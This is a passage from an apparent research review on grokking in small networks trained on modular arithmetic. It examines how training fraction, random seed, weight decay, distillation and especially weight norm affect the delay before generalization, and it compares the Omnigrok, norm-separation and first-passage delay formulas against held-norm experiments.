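Training for longer does not remove the problem, because seeds differ so much. Manir and Rupa also trained five two-layer MLPs on 20% of the table. Three generalized between steps 22,000 and 34,000, one generalized at step 212,000, and one had not generalized by step 400,000. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found the critical fraction hard to locate because generalization takes so long near it. Gromov could not rule out that a network trained with plain gradient descent on about 20% of the data would generalize after an extremely long time. The critical fraction also depended on the optimizer and fell as the modulus grew. Gromov expects that choosing the training equations deliberately would lower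 it further.

One way to handle the variation is to report how many seeds generalize at each dataset size. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, did this with a transformer of about 12,000 parameters. The inputs were four digits, and one of the tasks was a·b + c·d modulo 10. None of the ten seeds generalized with about 8% of the possible inputs, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. For modulus 7, the threshold was lower, at about 10%. This does not contradict Gromov's finding that larger moduli need smaller fractions, because Ootani changed only the number of possible answers and kept the inputs the same.

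Ootani attributes the failures at 8% to a shortage of data. But each run was limited to a fixed number of epochs, up to 1,500, with batches of 16, so a run on 8% of the inputs got only a fifth as many weight updates as a run on 40%. Smaller training sets need more updates, so a limit in epochs is most likely to stop those runs too early.

Singh and colleagues did get networks to generalize on 20% of the table within their training budget by using knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a trained "teacher" as well as the correct answers. The teacher had generalized after training on 35% of the table for modulus 113, while the students' table used modulus 107. The students generalized quickly, with or without weight decay.

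These students had more information to learn from than the answers in 20% of a table. A correct answer modulo 107 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, while a full list of probabilities can carry much more. According to *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), such probabilities can even leak a teacher's information about examples that the student never sees. Here the teacher could not simply pass on the missing answers, because the two tables agree on only about half of the student's pairs. Singh and colleagues also took the probabilities from the operator's position in the input, which comes before the modulus, so that the student would learn about addition in general. The teacher may have conveyed something that both tables share, such as the order of the symbols, which a student would otherwise have to work out from its own equations.

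The student's success with a teacher at 20% therefore does not show that its own equations were too few to generalize from. Testing that would require training the same student without a teacher for far longer than 30,000 iterations. Manir and Rupa's transformers all generalized on 20% of a smaller table without a teacher, so the teacher may only have sped up generalization.

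## Does the weight norm set the waiting time?

The weight-norm account gives a numerical estimate of the delay before generalization, which the circuit-efficiency account does not explain. In this account, the network first memorizes its training equations with large weights. Weight decay then shrinks the weights, and the network generalizes once their norm has fallen into a suitable range.

### From a shrinking norm to a waiting time

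The estimate in Liu and colleagues' *Omnigrok* starts from a map of the loss. They trained networks at one fixed norm after another and recorded the training and test loss at each. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L: it is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and near zero above some norm w_c. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point near w_c. A network with a norm w₀ well above w_c can therefore fit the training data while failing on the test data. The training gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay shrinks the norm as w₀e^(−γt), where γ is the decay rate. The norm reaches w_c after

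t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

For one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, generalization time was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. Starting with smaller weights and holding their norm constant almost removed the delay.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* turns this into a law for the squared norm V:

delay ∝ ln(V_mem/V\*)/(ηλ).

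Here V_mem is the squared norm at memorization, V\* is its value at generalization (the paper itself uses the norm after generalization), η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the law to AdamW. It treats the delay as a first-passage time, the time a changing quantity takes to reach a threshold. The constant in front becomes 1/(2κ), with κ measured from training runs. In the main configuration, V_mem is about 11,900, V\* about 2,500, κ about 0.25 and ηλ 0.001, which gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

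The norm-separation paper reports 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. In sparse parity, the task is to tell whether a few particular bits of a longer string contain an odd number of ones. The weight norm on that task was higher at the end than at memorization, and there was no delay, as the law predicts. On addition, raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the mean generalization time from 12,700 steps to 2,100. That is a factor of six, whereas 1/λ scaling alone would give ten. Lowering the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.0001 raised the mean generalization time from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 120, whereas 1/η scaling would give 20.

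The norm ratio explains less than these rates do. Between moduli 53 and 127, the calculated and measured delays correlate well (0.91), but the calculated delay falls by a factor of only 1.7, while the measured delay falls by a factor of 3.6. Multiplication modulo 97 had a delay 3.5 times as long as addition, but the difference in norms accounts for an increase of only about a fifth. The longer delay for multiplication is odd in any case, because the multiplication and addition tables are nearly the same once the symbols are renamed.

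The first-passage formula did better on new runs. After calibrating it on one configuration, Truong and colleagues predicted the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, with an average error of 17.7% over delays that spanned a factor of 41. But the ratio V\*/V_mem varied little between configurations of the same architecture, with a standard deviation of about 14% of its mean. If that ratio is nearly constant, so is its logarithm, and the formula reduces to a constant divided by ηλ, so data can have little effect on the predicted delay.

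### Where the training fraction could enter

Neither formula contains the training fraction. With η and λ fixed, the fraction can change the delay only through V_mem, V\* or how fast the norm actually falls.

In experiments, more training data shortens the wait, and V_mem may well change in the wrong direction to explain this. Varma and colleagues found that memorizing more random labels takes a larger norm for the same output score. If a larger training set raises V_mem and nothing else changes, ln(V_mem/V\*) rises too, and the wait should get longer.

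It is unclear whether V_mem rises with the training fraction. The norm-separation paper trained on half the table in all its modular runs, and Kataria sorted the runs with norm measurements by generalization time, not by training fraction. The nearest evidence is the norm-separation paper's modulus sweep, where V_mem fell from 5,366 to 3,207 as larger moduli increased the training set from about 1,400 equations to 8,100.

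One likely reason is that V_mem is the norm at the moment of memorization, not the smallest norm at which the network could memorize the training set. Larger training sets took longer to memorize, which gave weight decay more time to reduce the norm. In a separate set of ten runs at modulus 97, nine memorized by step 800 with V_mem around 3,900, and one memorized at step 1,200 with V_mem at 2,256. A falling V_mem would predict the correct direction for the effect of more data. However, the run with the low V_mem had a delay of 1,000 steps, the same as the average for the ten runs.

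The size of the effect is a bigger problem than its sign, because a logarithm grows slowly. On S5, cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% multiplied generalization time by at least 5.4, with η and λ unchanged. Suppose V_mem was 4.75 times V\* at 30%, as in the first-passage example. For the logarithm of V_mem/V\* to grow 5.4-fold, V_mem would have to be about 4,500 times V\* at 25%. In the modulus sweep, the ratio of V_mem to the final V ranged from 7.5 to 28.5.

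Manir and Rupa provide a check at a low training fraction. In one of their transformers, trained on 20% of the addition table, the root-mean-square weight fell from 0.126 at the start to 0.0254 at generalization, so V fell by a factor of 25. At the rate fitted in the first-passage paper for one-layer transformers, that would take about 6,700 steps, but the delay was 58,000 steps. The norm may have peaked above its starting value during memorization, but V would have to fall by a factor of about a trillion for shrinkage at that rate to last 58,000 steps. Something other than steady shrinkage must therefore account for most of the delay.

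More data could also shorten the delay by raising V\*, so that the norm has less far to fall. *Omnigrok* finds something like this for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits: larger training sets widen the range of norms at which test error is low. Modular addition looks different. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained two-layer MLPs on addition modulo 59 and recorded the norm when held-out accuracy reached 90%:

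| Training fraction | 30% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at generalization | 56.4 | 55.9 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 |

The values lie within 3% of each other and do not rise steadily with the data, so V\* cannot explain much of the effect on this task. On sparse parity, the norm at generalization did change with the amount of data.

*Omnigrok* has a second estimate that does include data, based on a toy version of ordinary addition. It tracks the norm together with the "messiness" of the representation, meaning how far the symbols' positions are from an evenly spaced line. Weight decay first lowers the norm until the training loss is about to rise. The network then slides along the boundary between low and high training loss towards a tidy representation. Weight decay pushes only towards smaller norms, so it moves the network slowly if the boundary runs almost at right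 angles to that push. If θ is the angle between them, the time is

t = (L + h tan θ)/(ηγ),

where L is the distance to cover in log norm, h is the distance in messiness and η is the decoder's learning rate. The angle was smaller with 55 training examples than with 45, which makes the wait shorter. With 35 or 25, the boundary did not lead to the generalizing solution at all. If L and h are equal, an increase in θ from 45° to 80° makes the wait 3.3 times as long.

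This explanation gets the direction right, and it can produce a steep rise because tan θ grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. But the data act through the shape of the training loss as the representation changes, and weight decay only drives that change. The explanation is therefore closer to the one based on learned representations than to the one in which the norm simply falls to a threshold.

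### Holding the norm in place

Manir and Rupa argue for a weight-norm threshold because different networks generalized at similar norms. In five networks of width 512, the root-mean-square weight at generalization averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, while the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. Each network was trained with only one seed. All five used the same 20% of the table, so the comparison cannot show whether the threshold depends on data.

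They also report that networks with GELU and ReLU activations generalized at nearly the same norm but with a 6.9-fold difference in delay. Those two networks had different weight decays; with equal weight decay, the difference is 3.3-fold. In all these runs the norm fell quickly towards a low plateau. Near a plateau, a network has about the same norm whenever it generalizes, so similar norms do not show that reaching a particular norm triggers generalization.

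Truong and colleagues tested this by intervening. After their MLPs had memorized 40% of the addition table modulo 59, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at generalization, 54.6. With 16 seeds per setting, the median generalization times were:

| Held norm | Multiple of usual value | Median steps |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
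| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The last median is slightly too low because some seeds had not generalized by the 30,000-step limit. In a repeat with a higher limit, all of them did. So generalization doesn't require one particular norm, but the norm strongly affects how long it takes. Up to about 1.25 times the usual norm, each extra 10% roughly doubled the waiting time.

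Several controls support the claim that the weight norm affects the waiting time. Holding the norm at its usual value caused no delay, so the rescaling itself was not responsible. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm drifted back. Holding the norm low gave about the same speed-up as stronger weight decay, but no weight decay setting reproduced the long waits at high norms.

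These results don't explain the effect of the training fraction, because every run with a held norm used 40% of the table. For the norm to explain that effect, networks trained on less data would have to have higher norms during the wait. The norms at generalization differ by less than 3% across training fractions from 30% to 65%, and on the held-norm curve a 3% difference changes the waiting time by only about 25%.

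A direct test would hold the weight norm at the same value across several training fractions. If networks with less data still took much longer to generalize, the level of the norm could not be the reason. *Omnigrok* comes close by training transformers at fixed norms on different fractions of the addition table modulo 113. The transformers still needed about 25% of the table to generalize. That result concerns the loss they reached, not the time they took, but it shows that the amount of data still matters when the norm is fixed.

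Layer normalization, which most transformers use, further weakens the link between weight norm and waiting time. It rescales the activations inside a network to a standard size, so making the weights before it larger has little effect on the output. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalization, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at generalization varied by 15–17% across training fractions. Only the norm of the unembedding, the final weights that produce the output scores, stayed nearly constant. Holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value at most doubled the time to generalization.

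Without layer normalization, the same model was even more sensitive to the norm than the MLP. Holding the norm at 1.15 times its usual value, rather than 0.85 times, increased the median waiting time from 718 steps to 73,966. The total norm therefore matters most where it controls the scale of the network's outputs.

### When the norm does not fall

Both delay formulas give an infinite wait when weight decay is zero, but Power and colleagues' modular-division network generalized without weight decay. Liu and colleagues also saw a late drop in test loss without it, in a network that predicted a molecular property and started from weights three times their usual size. They infer that training has some implicit regularization, a built-in tendency towards simpler solutions.

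That reply defends the norm account only if the norm falls. Singh and colleagues reported generalization with rising norms, and Truong and colleagues cite two further cases. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, found the same pattern on images and film reviews without weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, induced grokking by favouring sparse or low-rank weights, and the Euclidean norm often grew as the network generalized. Truong and colleagues respond by limiting their claim to settings where the norm sets the scale of the outputs. This is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that grokking consists of a falling norm.

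A different objection is that, in Kataria's measurements, the norm at memorization did not predict generalization time (a rank correlation of 0.06), although networks whose norms fell faster did generalize sooner. The delay formulas are compatible with this weak correlation, since doubling V_mem adds only a constant number of steps. Also, only 14 runs had a delay worth measuring, so a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 would fit the result.

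Kataria conjectures that networks generalize when the weight norm has fallen to 30–50% of its value at memorization. Weight decay would set how fast the norm shrinks, and the training fraction would set how far it must shrink. But the conjecture also supposes that the required percentage is roughly the same in every configuration, so it is not obvious how the training fraction could change it.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that weight decay also prevents rounding errors from stopping learning. A network that has memorized its training set can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, without changing any answer. Eventually its scores become so large that rounding errors reduce the gradient to zero. Weight decay avoids this by limiting the size of the scores. Prieto and colleagues got networks to generalize without weight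 decay by replacing the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with a more stable one. They also made generalization fast by removing the part of the gradient that only scales the weights.

This explanation fits the held-norm experiment fairly well. Larger weights produce larger scores, which weaken the training signal, so a high norm could slow learning even if there is no threshold to cross. But it does not yet account for why the waiting time depends so steeply on the training fraction.

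Scaling the weights also leaves their direction unchanged, and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* finds that direction matters. In its main configuration, networks generalized only after their weights had turned by about 47° from their direction at memorization. When the norm was frozen or weight decay was turned off at memorization, the weights turned by only about 12°, and none of the six networks generalized before training ended. In the runs that did generalize, the norm settled about four times as fast as the direction. If turning is the slow part, the training data could change the waiting time by changing the gradient's direction, even when the norm follows the same path.
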